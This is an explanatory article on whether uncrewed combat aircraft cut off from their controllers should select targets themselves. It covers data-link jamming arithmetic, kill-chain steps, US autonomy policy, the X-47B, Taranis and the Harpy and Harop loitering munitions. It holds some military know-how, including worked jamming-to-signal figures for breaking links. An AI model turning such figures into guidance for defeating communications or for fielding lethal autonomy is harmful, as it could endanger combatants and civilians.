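# Combat aircraft cut off from their controllers, and whether they should choose their own targets

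## How a combat aircraft loses its link, and what checking a target involves

An uncrewed combat aircraft carries weapons but no pilot. Its controllers work from a ground station, a command centre or the cockpit of another aircraft. They direct it over a data link, the radio or satellite connection that carries their orders to the aircraft and its sensor data back. The best-known example is the American MQ-9 Reaper, a propeller-driven aircraft whose crews often fly it from another continent. The insurgents it mostly hunted in its early years could do little to disrupt its data link, but a state with modern air defences can disrupt it severely. An aircraft that enters contested airspace, where an enemy can attack both aircraft and their communications, may have no usable data link for a few minutes or for the whole mission. Places and periods without a usable link are called communications-denied.

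Some argue that an aircraft that loses its link must find and attack targets by itself or be useless where it matters most. Others answer that nobody could check what it attacks. To follow the dispute, readers need a little radio engineering, because a link can fail in several ways, and what the operator can still do varies widely among them. Readers also need to know fairly exactly what the operator does before an attack.

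### What a data link carries

The aircraft sends much more data than it receives. Orders, such as a new heading, a direction for the camera or permission to release a weapon, need only a few thousand bits per second. The aircraft sends back its position and fuel state, which also need little capacity, and the video and radar images that operators use to judge what they are looking at. Live video takes millions of bits per second.

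A line-of-sight link runs straight from one antenna to the other, so hills and the curve of the Earth can block it. From a 10-metre mast, a controller can reach an aircraft flying at 10,000 metres up to about 425 km away, but an aircraft at 100 metres only up to about 54 km away. An aircraft that flies low to stay under enemy radar therefore loses direct contact at a much shorter distance.

A satellite link gets round the horizon by relaying the signal through space. The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, describes it as the main method for most sophisticated drone operations. Because a geostationary satellite orbits about 36,000 km up, each message takes around a quarter of a second to arrive, and the signal arrives weak, which makes it easier to jam.

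The length of the link depends on where the controller sits. The US Air Force plans to fly jet-powered drones alongside its fighters, and *Cockpit or Command Center*, a 2024 study from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares two ways of commanding them. A pilot in a nearby cockpit can react quickly to a changing fight, while controllers in a command centre have a wider view of the campaign but may be very far away.

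Satellite navigation is separate from the data link. An aircraft works out its position from GPS signals, which it only receives, and an enemy can jam either GPS or the data link without jamming the other.

### Jammer against controller

Jamming means transmitting radio noise or false signals so that a receiver cannot pick out the wanted signal. An enemy has to jam the aircraft's receiver to block incoming orders, and the ground station or relay satellite to block the video the aircraft sends back.

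The power that reaches a receiver rises in proportion to the power transmitted and falls with the square of the distance. In the U.S. Air Force Academy's *Electromagnetic Attack*, a course text, the standard case is a jammer against a radar. The radar's pulse has to go out and come back, so its echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, while the jamming makes a single trip. A data link gives the jammer no such head start. Orders and jamming both travel one way, and the contest comes down to who is closer and who is louder:

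J/S = (P_j / P_s) × (d_s / d_j)²

J/S is the ratio of jamming to signal at the aircraft. P_j and P_s are the effective radiated powers of the jammer and the controller, and d_j and d_s are their distances from the aircraft. Effective radiated power is the transmitter's output multiplied by the gain of its antenna, which measures how tightly the antenna concentrates that output in one direction. Engineers give ratios like J/S in decibels (dB), where a factor of 10 is 10 dB, a factor of 100 is 20 dB and a factor of 1,000 is 30 dB.

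Suppose the controller is 100 km from the aircraft and an equally powerful jammer is 10 km from it. The jammer is ten times closer, so its signal arrives 100 times stronger than the controller's, or 20 dB. Military links can work through a good deal of interference, and one that tolerates 30 dB would keep working. That link fails once the jammer comes closer than a little over 3 km. At 2 km, for example, the jammer is fifty times closer than the controller and its signal arrives 2,500 times stronger, or 34 dB.

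Either side can change these numbers. If the controller is 50 km away instead of 100 km, the jammer at 2 km achieves only 28 dB and the link holds. *Jamming efficacy of communications links* (2022), from the electronic-warfare trade journal JED, gives the general rule that jamming is more effective against longer links. A jammer 10 km away can match its effect at 2 km by transmitting 25 times as much power, which a truck-mounted jammer may well have. These figures assume open air and aircraft antennas that receive equally well from every direction. In practice, the article attributes most improvement, for both communicators and jammers, to better antennas. A directional antenna pointed at the controller picks up less signal from other directions.

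The same arithmetic shows why planners worry about satellite links. A jammer 100 km from the aircraft would deliver a signal about 51 dB stronger than a satellite 36,000 km away with the same effective power. In practice, the satellite's concentrated beam and the aircraft's dish, which points at the sky and picks up little from the ground, offset much of this difference.

A link's remaining tolerance to jamming comes largely from spreading its signal. If a transmitter spreads 10 kilobits per second of orders across a band 10 megahertz wide, a receiver set to the same pattern can gather the signal back together while the jamming stays spread out. The gain is roughly the ratio of bandwidth to data rate, here 1,000, or 30 dB. For 5 megabits per second of video in the same band, the gain is only about 2, or 3 dB. These are round numbers that ignore losses, but they show why, as jamming gets stronger,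 a link loses video long before it loses orders.

### Silence, and links that half work

An aircraft can also go silent without being jammed. The Hoover Institution notes that electronic-warfare sensors are good at tracing radio emissions to their source, so they can locate both a drone and its control station. A commander who sends an aircraft past dense air defences therefore has good reason to order it to stop transmitting.

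The aircraft can make itself harder to find by transmitting in short bursts, at low power, through a directional antenna, or while hopping between frequencies. Taken too far, these measures leave the controller's receiver unable to separate the signal from the background noise. They also conflict with the obvious answer to jamming, which is to transmit at higher power. Caitlin Lee of the Mitchell Institute, an air-power think tank, said in Breaking Defense's 2022 interview *For UAS to operate in contested airspace, autonomy is key* that "the existence of the datalink itself is a vulnerability."

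Better links may ease the problem. Mobility Engineering Technology's *How AI And Supervised Autonomy Will Change Combat* points to satellites in low orbit, which are harder to jam, and to laser links, which distant radio jammers cannot disrupt. Laser beams are also narrow and hard to intercept, though the Hoover Institution describes laser links between aircraft in flight as still at an early stage. How much of a future battlefield will be communications-denied therefore depends partly on how these links develop.

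An aircraft that is not transmitting can still receive orders, including an order to call off an attack, but its controllers cannot see what it is about to hit. This is one form of partial denial, which is more usual than a complete loss of the link. *AI and autonomy in contested operations* (Daniels, 2026) uses the US military's phrase for partial denial, "denied, degraded, intermittent, and limited", and lists causes including jamming, cyber attacks and anti-satellite weapons. The US Army's 1992 jamming manual, *FM 34-40-7*, already counted jamming as a success if it forced an enemy onto another frequency or a less reliable means of communication without cutting him off.

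A link may cut in and out as the aircraft banks or passes behind a ridge. It may also become very slow. At 10 kilobits per second, a compressed photograph of 100 kilobytes takes 80 seconds to arrive. That may be fast enough for someone to look at a picture of a parked missile launcher and answer yes or no, but it is too slow to be useful for a car in moving traffic.

An aircraft with a working radio can still be cut off if an attack knocks out its controllers' command post. The Mitchell Institute (2026) calls the US system of fixed air command posts "brittle" against a well-armed enemy, who can degrade it with long-range strikes as well as electronic attack.

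When contact fails altogether, the aircraft follows its lost-link behaviour, a set of actions its operators programmed in advance, such as circling until contact returns or flying home. According to Mobility Engineering Technology, jamming a Reaper's satellite connection would not crash the aircraft, but could stop its operators from observing the area until the aircraft got clear of the disruption.

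### The steps of an attack

Militaries divide an attack into steps and call the sequence the kill chain. The names of the steps vary, and the table below uses a common version. The last column describes today's remotely operated aircraft.

| Step | What happens | Does it need a human over the link? |
|---|---|---|
| Find | A sensor picks up something that may be a target | No. Software can search and alert an operator |
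| Identify | Software or a person works out what the object is | Usually. Software suggests, and an operator confirms from images |
| Track | The sensor keeps hold of the object as it moves | No |
| Decide | A person chooses the object as a target and approves the attack | Yes, unless someone chose it before launch or before the link failed |
| Fire | The aircraft releases a weapon, which steers to the target | Usually for the command to release. Software can time the shot and steer |
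| Assess | A person checks what the weapon hit | Yes, after the attack |

Software could already do much of this without anyone watching. The governing US policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). As long as the operator chooses the targets, the directive allows software to acquire, track and identify possible targets, draw the operator's attention to them, rank the ones already selected, time the shot, and handle terminal guidance, the onboard steering that brings a weapon onto its target in the last part of its flight.

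That choice can happen before the flight. In the planning cycle that CSIS describes, staff in a command centre propose, review and rank targets before they assign any aircraft to them. If the target is a bridge, people finish most of their work before take-off, and the aircraft or missile could fly the whole mission without a link. People cannot do that work in advance for tanks that nobody has found yet.

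Assessment is easy to overlook because it comes after the attack. In her Breaking Defense interview, Lee argued that even an aircraft authorized to attack alone would need communications at some point, to report the result. That report also matters because software that has mistaken one kind of vehicle for another will probably do so again, and without a report nobody can step in before the next attack.

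### Is it the right kind of object, is it a lawful target, and is that still so?

Target verification means checking, before an attack, that the target is the right kind of object, that the attacker may lawfully strike it, and that both are still true at the moment of attack.

Lee uses the example of a drone whose software can recognise the S-300, a Soviet-designed surface-to-air missile system, and alert a human when it finds one. Recognising an S-300 means identifying the type of object, which the aircraft's sensors and software can attempt alone because the evidence is in the image or the radar return.

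An operator who has identified an S-300 launcher must still judge whether attacking it is allowed. Russia and Ukraine both inherited S-300s from the Soviet Union, so in their war even a perfect identification of the type doesn't show whose launcher it is. The launcher may also stand beside an occupied block of flats, or its crew may be trying to surrender. Some of the information an operator needs to judge this is visible from the air, but much of it is in reports of where friendly troops are, lists of protected sites, and the rules that commanders have set for the operation. Planners can load some of that into the aircraft before it leaves, but the rest can reach it only over the link.

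The situation can change between the approval of a target and the attack. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If they drove at 30 km/h, each could be anywhere within 10 km of its old position, an area of more than 300 square kilometres. The drones may find tanks there, but these may not be the ones the commander approved, and the article leaves open whether the swarm should have authority to hunt for them. Other changes, such as a ceasefire or a friendly unit's advance into the area, may not show in the drones' images at all. Even a one-way link is very useful in these cases, because a short message can cancel the attack.

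A claim that a system recognises targets with 95 per cent accuracy therefore refers only to how well it identifies the kind of object. An operator at the other end of the link may be looking at the same blurred image as the software, and can misread it too. But the operator also has access to other people's knowledge and the chance to wait and look again.

### Who selects the target: the three US categories

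The Department of Defense classifies weapons by how much of the target selection the machine does. A semi-autonomous weapon is one "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once switched on, can choose targets and attack them "without further intervention by an operator". The department treats operator-supervised autonomous weapons as a subtype of autonomous weapon. They also select and engage targets themselves, but their design lets operators watch them and stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

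The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), written for members of Congress, matches these categories to the looser phrases common in public debate: a human is "in the loop" for semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" for operator-supervised ones, and "out of the loop" for fully autonomous ones. The White House ordered a review of the directive in 2026, but *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026), a philosophical paper from November, still uses the 2023 wording as the American definition.

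Whether a weapon counts as autonomous can depend on the meaning of "specific target group". The directive's examples are a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of vessels, and it excludes a general class of targets or a particular model of tank. An operator who approves "those tanks on that road" has selected a target group. If the operator instead approves "any tank of this model", the weapon that searches for one is autonomous, because the operator has not selected a specific group. The scattered formation in Just Security's example falls somewhere between these cases, and the definition does not settle whether it qualifies.

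How clever the software is does not enter into it. The Congressional Research Service makes the point directly: the categories rest principally on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, and not on technical sophistication. Lundgren and Wood show how far this goes. By the ordinary meaning of the words, a landmine is an autonomous weapon, since it goes off with no operator involved, and so is a missile that homes on radar emissions. A purely mechanical device can qualify. (The directive itself exempts mines from its rules.)

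Some weapons with capable software count as semi-autonomous because of how people use them. The Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, can recognise and track targets and, according to Just Security, carry out a whole mission alone. Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator must still make the final decision on each attack. Without that step, the Altius would be an autonomous weapon, with no change to its software. The directive also counts some homing missiles that lock onto a target only after launch as semi-autonomous, provided crews use tactics that maximise the chance that the seeker has only the chosen target in view when it switches on.

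US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons. Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which, the Congressional Research Service explains, does not have to mean manual control of the weapon. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a 2026 news report, a Defense Department official cited the directive to support the claim that a human operator "has always been in the loop", although the directive does not require this.

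Losing the link affects the categories differently. A semi-autonomous weapon can continue to a target that an operator has already chosen, but an earlier Department of Defense text expressly required that such weapons on uncrewed aircraft not choose new targets after losing contact. An operator-supervised weapon can still select and attack targets without the link, but nobody can stop it unless someone nearby has another way to intervene.

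## X-47B and Taranis: what a strike drone may do once it is cut off

The US Navy's X-47B and Taranis, built by the British company BAE Systems, were experimental stealth jets without cockpits that flew in the 2010s. The X-47B never carried weapons, and BAE has described only simulated attacks by Taranis. But their successors were supposed to bomb targets in contested airspace, so planners had to decide what such an aircraft may do when its controllers cannot reach it.

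### The X-47B and the strike drone the Navy did not buy

Northrop Grumman built two X-47Bs, which flew between 2011 and 2015. In 2013 the X-47B became the first uncrewed aircraft to take off from an aircraft carrier and land on one autonomously. In April 2015 it became the first to refuel in flight, taking on 4,000 pounds of fuel from a tanker. The Navy spent more than $1.4 billion on the demonstration, according to Gertler's *History of the Navy UCLASS Program Requirements* (2015), a Congressional Research Service report.

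All that money went into flying. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) points out that the X-47B had neither weapons nor the sensors needed for an attack. Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, led the Pentagon group that drafted American policy on autonomy in weapons, and his writings are the fullest early statement of the problem of aircraft cut off from their controllers.

The Navy planned to use what it learned from the X-47B to build an operational aircraft called UCLASS, for Unmanned Carrier-Launched Airborne Surveillance and Strike. An earlier joint programme with the Air Force had aimed at "deep, denied enemy territory", and in 2011 the Pentagon's requirements council still wanted UCLASS to work in highly contested airspace. But in December 2012 the council favoured surveillance where the aircraft would face little threat. By 2014 the Navy wanted round-the-clock patrols over uncontested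 airspace, with a light strike capability. Gertler attributes the change to the budget. The council had made affordability its first priority and capped the cost of the aircraft needed for one patrol orbit at $150 million.

Officials kept arguing over whether UCLASS should be mainly for surveillance or for strikes. *Unmanned Carrier-Based Aircraft System* (2016), from GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, found that the argument had delayed the main contract by about three years. In February 2016 the Defense Department ended the argument by turning UCLASS into a refuelling drone, later named the MQ-25. A defence official told Breaking Defense (2016) that getting some uncrewed aircraft to sea, and getting the F-35 fighter there faster, mattered more "in this budget" than a stealthy drone. The official quoted by Fighter Sweep said of an uncrewed bomber, "We don't have enough money." A tanker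 would at least free the Navy's fighters from refuelling one another and extend their range.

Scharre offers another explanation, that the American services resist giving combat jobs to drones. He notes that Congress was pressing for a strike drone, and that Chinese anti-ship missiles could already outrange the carrier's fighters. The two explanations are compatible, since a tight budget forces a service to set priorities and habit influences them. Neither explanation involves lost links, and the Navy gave up the strike drone before it had to say publicly what one should do without its controllers.

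### Taranis: software finds the target, a commander approves it

Taranis first flew on 10 August 2013, for 15 minutes. Its trials took place at the Woomera range in South Australia. By 2016 British industry and government had spent just over £200 million on it. In the second phase of trials, over the winter of 2013–14, it flew a complete mission with a simulated attack. AINonline's *Thundering Success for Taranis UCAV Demonstrator* (2014) lists the steps: fly to a search area, detect and locate a target, work out an attack, simulate it, assess the damage, attack again, return and land.

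AINonline's *Taranis Flight Test Details Described* (2016) explains how BAE divided the work between software and people. Planners gave the aircraft a box of airspace in which it could choose its own route and use its sensor to search for objects that fitted criteria set in advance, such as vehicles or aircraft shelters. When it found a match, the aircraft sent a picture to the ground station and set up an attack only if the mission commander approved. A second attack also needed authorization. During the search, the test team inserted simulated anti-aircraft missile sites to see whether the software would steer around them.

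So Taranis's software already handled the steps of the kill chain before and after the commander's decision. BAE could have removed the commander from the process by changing only a rule, without a new sensor or airframe.

The disclosed trials reveal little about how Taranis would behave without a link. Woomera, the test site, is remote and has little radio interference. The engineers said they worried that a turn might put the aircraft's body between its antenna and the ground station. They did not have permission to discuss the third phase of trials, which ended in 2015.

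BAE presented a simulation at the 2016 Farnborough air show in which a drone stops transmitting, detects several surface-to-air missile sites and compares their positions with data it received earlier from a radar aircraft. The drone then renews contact with the ground station, where the mission commander reviews the target and gives permission. In this scenario, the link comes back when the commander needs it. A BAE executive stressed that the scenarios were open to debate.

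BAE and the British government firmly supported human approval for attacks, but their statements left some room for change. Sir Roger Carr, BAE's chairman, called autonomous weapons "very dangerous" and "fundamentally wrong" in 2016. Clive Marrison, the Taranis programme manager, said the same year that under the rules of engagement Britain had used in the past, releasing a weapon would always require a human element, but added that "the Rules of Engagement could change." After press reports that BAE was building in an option for attacks without approval, the British government said it had no intention of acquiring fully autonomous weapons.

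That promise was narrower than it sounds. Scharre explains that British doctrine at the time called a system autonomous only if it could understand a situation as well as a human. A drone that searched for targets and attacked them by following programmed rules would have counted as "automated", so Britain could have built one without breaking the promise.

### The case for letting the aircraft attack

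In an interview with The Cipher Brief, *A Revolution in Artificial Intelligence*, Scharre asked what a combat drone should do when an enemy jams its communications. Should it come home, or stay and take pictures? May it strike fixed targets from a list? What if it comes across a new target that nobody has authorized, or someone shoots at it? In *Army of None* he adds that caution may mean giving up a valuable military advantage, and that few countries are open about their plans.

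The argument for a bolder answer has four premises and a conclusion:

1. In a major war, uncrewed aircraft will lose their data links.
2. Some of the targets behind enemy air defences matter a great deal, and they move.
3. No human will be near enough to approve an attack when the aircraft finds one.
4. Onboard software can recognise these targets well enough.
5. Therefore commanders should allow the aircraft to attack them.

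The first premise has become more widely accepted. Daniels advises American forces to presume that connectivity will be poor or absent in most future operations. Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* moves almost directly from that premise to the conclusion that fully autonomous weapons are necessary for defending the island where communications are impossible. On the second premise, Scharre (2018) told Congress that stealthy uncrewed aircraft that hunt mobile targets were among the investments the United States plainly needed. Mobile anti-aircraft missile launchers are an obvious example of such targets, because they endanger every other aircraft until someone destroys them.

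Trials are needed to establish whether software recognises targets well enough, and recognising the type of object is only one part of verifying a target. Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, told Scharre that machines might be able to select enemy radars by themselves "relatively soon". He expected few people to object to that use, but thought other targets were much harder to judge.

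Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if one also judges that the successful attacks are worth the mistaken ones. Caitlin Lee of the Mitchell Institute made this condition explicit when she told Breaking Defense that leaving the human out is an operational advantage if the military can minimise or eliminate civilian harm and attacks on friendly forces.

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, argues that the damage a failing system can do depends on how dangerous its task is and how long it runs before someone can correct it. A cut-off aircraft can keep making the same mistake until it runs out of weapons or comes home, and every other aircraft with the same software may be making it too. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, acknowledges that autonomy is valuable where communications are denied, but calls for Congress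 to set a legal minimum of human involvement in decisions to kill.

### If the other side does not hold back

Another argument for autonomy is that America's adversaries may adopt it first. Robert Work, US deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, told Scharre that he could imagine America fielding weapons that decide for themselves whom to attack, and when, only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage from it. Philip Breedlove, a retired general who once commanded NATO's forces in Europe, told The Cipher Brief that America's opponents would be "eminently less concerned with collateral damage". Larry Schuette, research director at the Office of Naval Research, expected the armed services to oppose autonomous hunter-killers "until we decide we can't live without them". He compared this to the US Navy's stance on unrestricted submarine warfare, which it insisted throughout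 the 1920s and 1930s that it would never wage, and then ordered four and a half hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

Schuette may well be right about how militaries behave, but an enemy's lack of restraint doesn't help an aircraft tell one launcher from another. It does change how much a military could lose by holding back, and so the judgement about whether the aircraft's mistakes are worth accepting.

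Work particularly feared an enemy operating "at machine speed" while Americans operated at human speed. This is a serious worry in missile defence, where a crew may have only seconds to act, but less so in a hunt for a launcher. The hunt can take many minutes, and a commander may need only a few seconds to look at a picture and answer.

It is also unclear what the adversaries are doing. The former CIA analyst Martijn Rasser said of China's military AI that "we don't really know how good the Chinese are". Given this uncertainty, each side may build autonomous weapons because it fears the other will. Scharre calls this a failure of collective action.

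### Six rules for a cut-off aircraft

The choices in Scharre's interview can be ranked roughly by risk. Before take-off, planners would program the aircraft to follow one of them, or a mixture, if it lost contact with its controllers.

| Rule | What the software must decide | What a human has approved |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | Whether the link has really failed, and which way home is safest | No attack |
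| Stay and watch in silence | Where to look, what to record, when to leave | No attack |
| Strike fixed targets from a list | Whether the aircraft is in the right place and the target is still there | Each target |
| Hunt one kind of mobile target in a set area | Whether an object is of that kind, and which one to attack if there are several | The kind of target, the area and perhaps a time limit |
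| Fire back when attacked | Whether this is an attack, where it came from, and how much force is proportionate | Self-defence in general |
| Attack whatever seems hostile | Who the enemy is, and whether an attack is lawful and worthwhile | The mission |

Returning to base is the safest rule for everyone on the ground, but an enemy who knows the rule can jam the aircraft's link to send it home instead of using missiles. An aircraft that stays and watches is still useful because it can report what it found once it regains its link.

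Cruise missiles already follow the rule for fixed targets, and an aircraft that follows it is still a semi-autonomous weapon. The rule can still lead to mistakes. Scharre retells an incident from the air war over Kosovo in April 1999, when two American F-15Es went to attack a radar in Serbia. One of them launched a bomb at coordinates from the air operations centre, and the crew steered it using the camera in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact the picture sharpened, and they saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left they ditched the bomb in an empty field. The recording showed a Serbian Orthodox church and no identifiable radar. A cut-off aircraft given the same coordinates would have needed software that could detect the mistake and abort the attack.

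A rule that allows the aircraft to hunt for mobile targets is the first that lets it choose the individual object to attack. That choice makes the aircraft an autonomous weapon, even if the search area is small.

In a 2016 paper, Scharre describes three postures for an aircraft cut off from its controllers. A "fail-safe" aircraft attacks only targets that humans approved beforehand, and protects itself with jamming or other non-lethal means. A "fail-dangerous" aircraft may also use limited, proportionate lethal force in self-defence, and a "fail-deadly" one may attack new, unapproved targets. He thinks the fail-dangerous posture might be warranted because its use of force is limited.

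There is a case for the opposite order, because a commander who permits a hunt has at least chosen the kind of target and the place, while with return fire the enemy chooses both. Kendall described the difficulty after watching an Israeli tank's defensive system shoot down a rocket-propelled grenade. If the system also fired back at the source of the shot, it might prevent a second shot and save the crew, but it could kill anyone who happened to be in the line of fire. A cut-off aircraft has no crew to save, which further weakens the case for lethal self-defence.

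Hardly anyone in these sources defends the last rule. Work was comfortable with weapons that search for and attack a programmed type of target in an area where planners have estimated the risk to others. Scharre concluded that Work didn't know what this implied for an uncrewed combat aircraft that made its own targeting decisions.

### A launcher last seen 30 minutes ago

Much of the dispute is about hunting mobile targets. Suppose a satellite photographs a missile launcher that can drive at 40 km/h, and a commander approves an attack on it. The strike drone loses its link on the way and arrives 30 minutes after the photograph, by which time the launcher could have driven up to 20 km.

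In half an hour the launcher can travel 20 km in any direction. The area in which it may now be is a circle:

A = π × (v × t)² = π × (40 × 0.5)² ≈ 1,257 square km

Here v is the launcher's speed and t is the time since anyone saw it. The circle covers about four-fifths of the area of Greater London. Its area grows with the square of the time, so a drone that arrives after an hour has four times as much area to search. These are upper limits, because the launcher may sit still for a while and has to follow winding roads when it moves. A good road map would rule out much of the circle.

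At 800 km/h, with a sensor that covers a strip 10 km wide, the drone can search the 1,257 square km area in just under ten minutes, though the launcher can go another 6 km in that time. This is a strong point in the case for autonomy, because an aircraft that can search for a moving target may well find it.

The commander's approval covered only one launcher, at one spot, in surroundings that the staff could examine. If they checked for civilians within 500 metres, they checked about 0.8 square km, and the circle of 20 km radius is 1,600 times larger. The drone may find a launcher of the right model 15 km away, beside a school, and its images may not show whether it is the same one, or even whose it is. To attack it, the drone needs a much wider permission, such as "any launcher of this model within 20 km, for the next hour", which turns a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one.

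Work recognized this and was not much troubled by it. He told Scharre that the key question was "What is your comfort level on target location error?" As weapons carry more computing power, he said, commanders can accept a larger error and let the weapon search. Before launch, they would estimate the danger to civilians and friendly forces across the whole area. He would "let the weapon decide" if they were fairly sure the area was empty of friendly forces.

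That is reasonable over open sea or empty desert. Over inhabited country, the estimate has to cover every place the launcher might go, and it goes out of date as people move. A commander could at least set a time limit on the approval. If the staff's estimate is reliable for only 100 square km, approval to attack a launcher that moves at 40 km/h should lapse after about eight and a half minutes, when the launcher could reach the edge of that area.

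### Could someone approve the attack after all?

The drone can search without a link. Human input matters only in the short time between the drone finding a launcher and attacking it. The third premise therefore has to mean that nobody can look at a picture and reply in that time, which is a stronger claim than that links will often fail.

Scharre disputed this premise in *Yes, Unmanned Combat Aircraft are the Future* (War on the Rocks, 2015), arguing that communications in contested airspace are not all-or-nothing. He reproduced a frame from the video of an F-15 strike in Iraq. It took up only 12 kilobytes but was clear enough to tell a tank or a missile launcher from a bus. The Serbian church was recognisable in 15 kilobytes.

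He wrote that a 1990s 56K modem could send two of the smaller frames each second, but he apparently confused bits with bytes. A 12-kilobyte frame is 96 kilobits, which takes about 1.7 seconds to send at 56 kilobits per second. The error barely weakens the argument, because even at 10 kilobits per second, a rate at which a spread-spectrum signal can withstand a great deal of jamming, the frame arrives in about ten seconds.

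The person who answers could sit in a crewed fighter nearby or, if relay aircraft pass the signal on, much farther back. Two aircraft at 10,000 metres can be about 820 km apart before the curve of the Earth comes between them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Study Urges USAF Advance Use of Robotics* reported that Scharre urged the Air Force in 2014 to build long-endurance drones as a "resilient airborne layer" that could replace lost satellites. American F-22 and F-35 fighters use links that are difficult to detect and jam, though such links have limited range and capacity.

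Jamming could still block the exchange, because the drone is close to the enemy when it finds the launcher. If the relay is 300 km away and a jammer with the same effective power is 5 km away, the jamming reaches the drone 3,600 times stronger than the relay's signal. A link that tolerates jamming only 1,000 times stronger than the signal would lose the commander's answer. But if the drone flies straight towards the relay, it regains the link within 5 km, or about 20 seconds at 800 km/h.

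Against a jammer 100 times as powerful, the drone would have to withdraw about 68 km to make contact. The round trip takes about ten minutes, and by then a launcher that has driven off may be anywhere in an area of nearly 150 square km. So BAE's Farnborough scenario, in which the drone finds the target without transmitting and then makes contact, works badly if the jammer is strong and the launcher is ready to leave, but well otherwise.

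Long-range missiles work well against fixed targets, so there is little reason to send a cut-off aircraft against those. Against moving targets, missiles have the same difficulty as the drone. A missile fired from 1,000 km away at 800 km/h takes 75 minutes to arrive. The target launcher can travel 50 km in that time, which expands the search area to more than 7,800 square km. A missile that averages 6,000 km/h arrives in ten minutes, but still has about 140 square km to search. Either someone sends the missile the launcher's new position, which requires a link, or the missile's own seeker has to choose the target.

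Supporters of autonomy also object to the other alternatives. Lee argues that although an air force can always change its data links, it must keep worrying about the enemy catching up. Relay aircraft are also targets, and a drone that sends a picture may reveal its position.

Scharre's own figures are the best argument against relying on a nearby crewed fighter. He calculated that keeping 16 crewed fighters over Taiwan from bases on Guam would take more than 500 aircraft, because pilots would spend most of an eight-hour sortie flying there and back. Fewer than 70 uncrewed fighters could keep the same number there. He meant this as an argument for buying drones, but it also implies that there may be no crewed fighter nearby much of the time.

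Scharre answers that the drones can then form their own chain of relays back to a human. In 2016 he still thought it "not clear how necessary" offensive autonomous weapons would be in contested areas, and Schuette also saw little need to go beyond weapons whose targets a person has chosen. In *Autonomous Functions of Unmanned Aircraft with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a thesis on a war with China, US Air Force major Hetherington found uses for fully autonomous aircraft but gave priority to autonomous munitions and to aircraft under human supervision. The third premise would be true wherever an enemy had broken the chain, until the relays were replaced.

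## Harpy and anti-ship missiles: weapons that search for a target without a link

Since the 1980s, militaries have had weapons that search for their own targets without a data link. Nobody could correct these weapons after launch, so their safety depended on what the people who launched them knew beforehand.

### Harpy: any radar of the right kind

Harpy is a loitering munition, an explosive drone that circles over an area until it finds a target. Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) built it to destroy air-defence radars. A crew fires it from a canister on land or on a ship towards an area where they expect to find them. Its seeker picks up radar emissions, and its software checks them against a stored library. If a signal matches, Harpy dives on the source and explodes, without a human approving the target.

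*HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition* (2025), a sales brochure from the weapon's maker, IAI, calls the Harpy "fully autonomous", and IAI's product page says crews can launch it without prior intelligence on the target's location.

Harpy can search for a target because it can stay in the air for hours. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) compares it with the HARM, an American missile that also homes in on radars. The HARM flies about 90 km at over 1,200 km/h and is in the air for roughly four and a half minutes, so a pilot who fires it without a particular radar as its target will probably waste it. Harpy flies up to 500 km at no more than 185 km/h, which gives it at least 2.7 hours in the air.

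Suppose a crew launches a Harpy 100 km from its search area, and its seeker can detect radars up to 10 km to either side. When the Harpy arrives, it can fly another 400 km and sweep 8,000 square km, nearly the area of Crete. More recent figures are higher. *Between Killer Robots and Flawless AI*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, says Harpy can stay over an area for up to nine hours.

Air forces had good reason to want the Harpy, since the alternative is to send pilots against the radars. A radar has to transmit to be useful. Its crew can switch off for a few minutes when a fast missile approaches, but if they stay silent for hours while a Harpy circles, they leave the sky undefended. Scharre lists Chile, China, India, South Korea and Turkey as buyers.

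It is much less clear how well Harpy picks its targets. The brochure claims "unmatched mission success in combat" but describes no engagement and gives no error rate. Harpy's long service strongly suggests that several armed forces found it acceptable, but is weak evidence of how often it hits the right radar.

### Harop puts an operator back

IAI later built Harop, which FlightGlobal's *Israel special IAI's Harop ups the stakes on SEAD* (suppression of enemy air defences) describes as a bigger, improved Harpy. Harop has a camera and a satellite link, so an operator can choose the target while the weapon circles. FlightGlobal listed six hours of endurance and a 23 kg warhead. IAI's *HAROP Long Range Loitering Munition* (2025) lists nine hours and says the operator can abort an attack.

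Scharre, in *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force*, took Harop as a sign that militaries prefer weapons that stay connected. A human in the loop makes a weapon less likely to hit the wrong target or be wasted on a miss. He found the same pattern in LOCAAS, an American loitering munition for hunting tanks. The United States never deployed the original, and a later version in development kept a human in the loop.

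Harop's targets explain much of the change. A radar reveals its type whenever it transmits, but IAI's list of targets for Harop includes tanks, command posts and supply depots, which may transmit nothing that identifies them. A supply depot can look like any other warehouse, and only its use makes it a military target, so somebody has to interpret the picture. IAI advertises "Man-in-the-loop attack, avoiding collateral damage" in its Harop brochure but not in its Harpy brochure. This is sales copy, but IAI evidently expects buyers to care about the human check.

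IAI still sells Harpy as well as Harop, though. IAI's *Mini HARPY* (2025) describes a 50 kg weapon with both kinds of seeker, a range of 100 km and an hour's endurance. The brochure advertises a "Man in the Loop" to avoid collateral damage, while the company's web page lists the weapon as both fully autonomous and man-in-the-loop. So the trend Scharre saw was real but partial, because customers want human approval for some targets and are willing to do without it for others.

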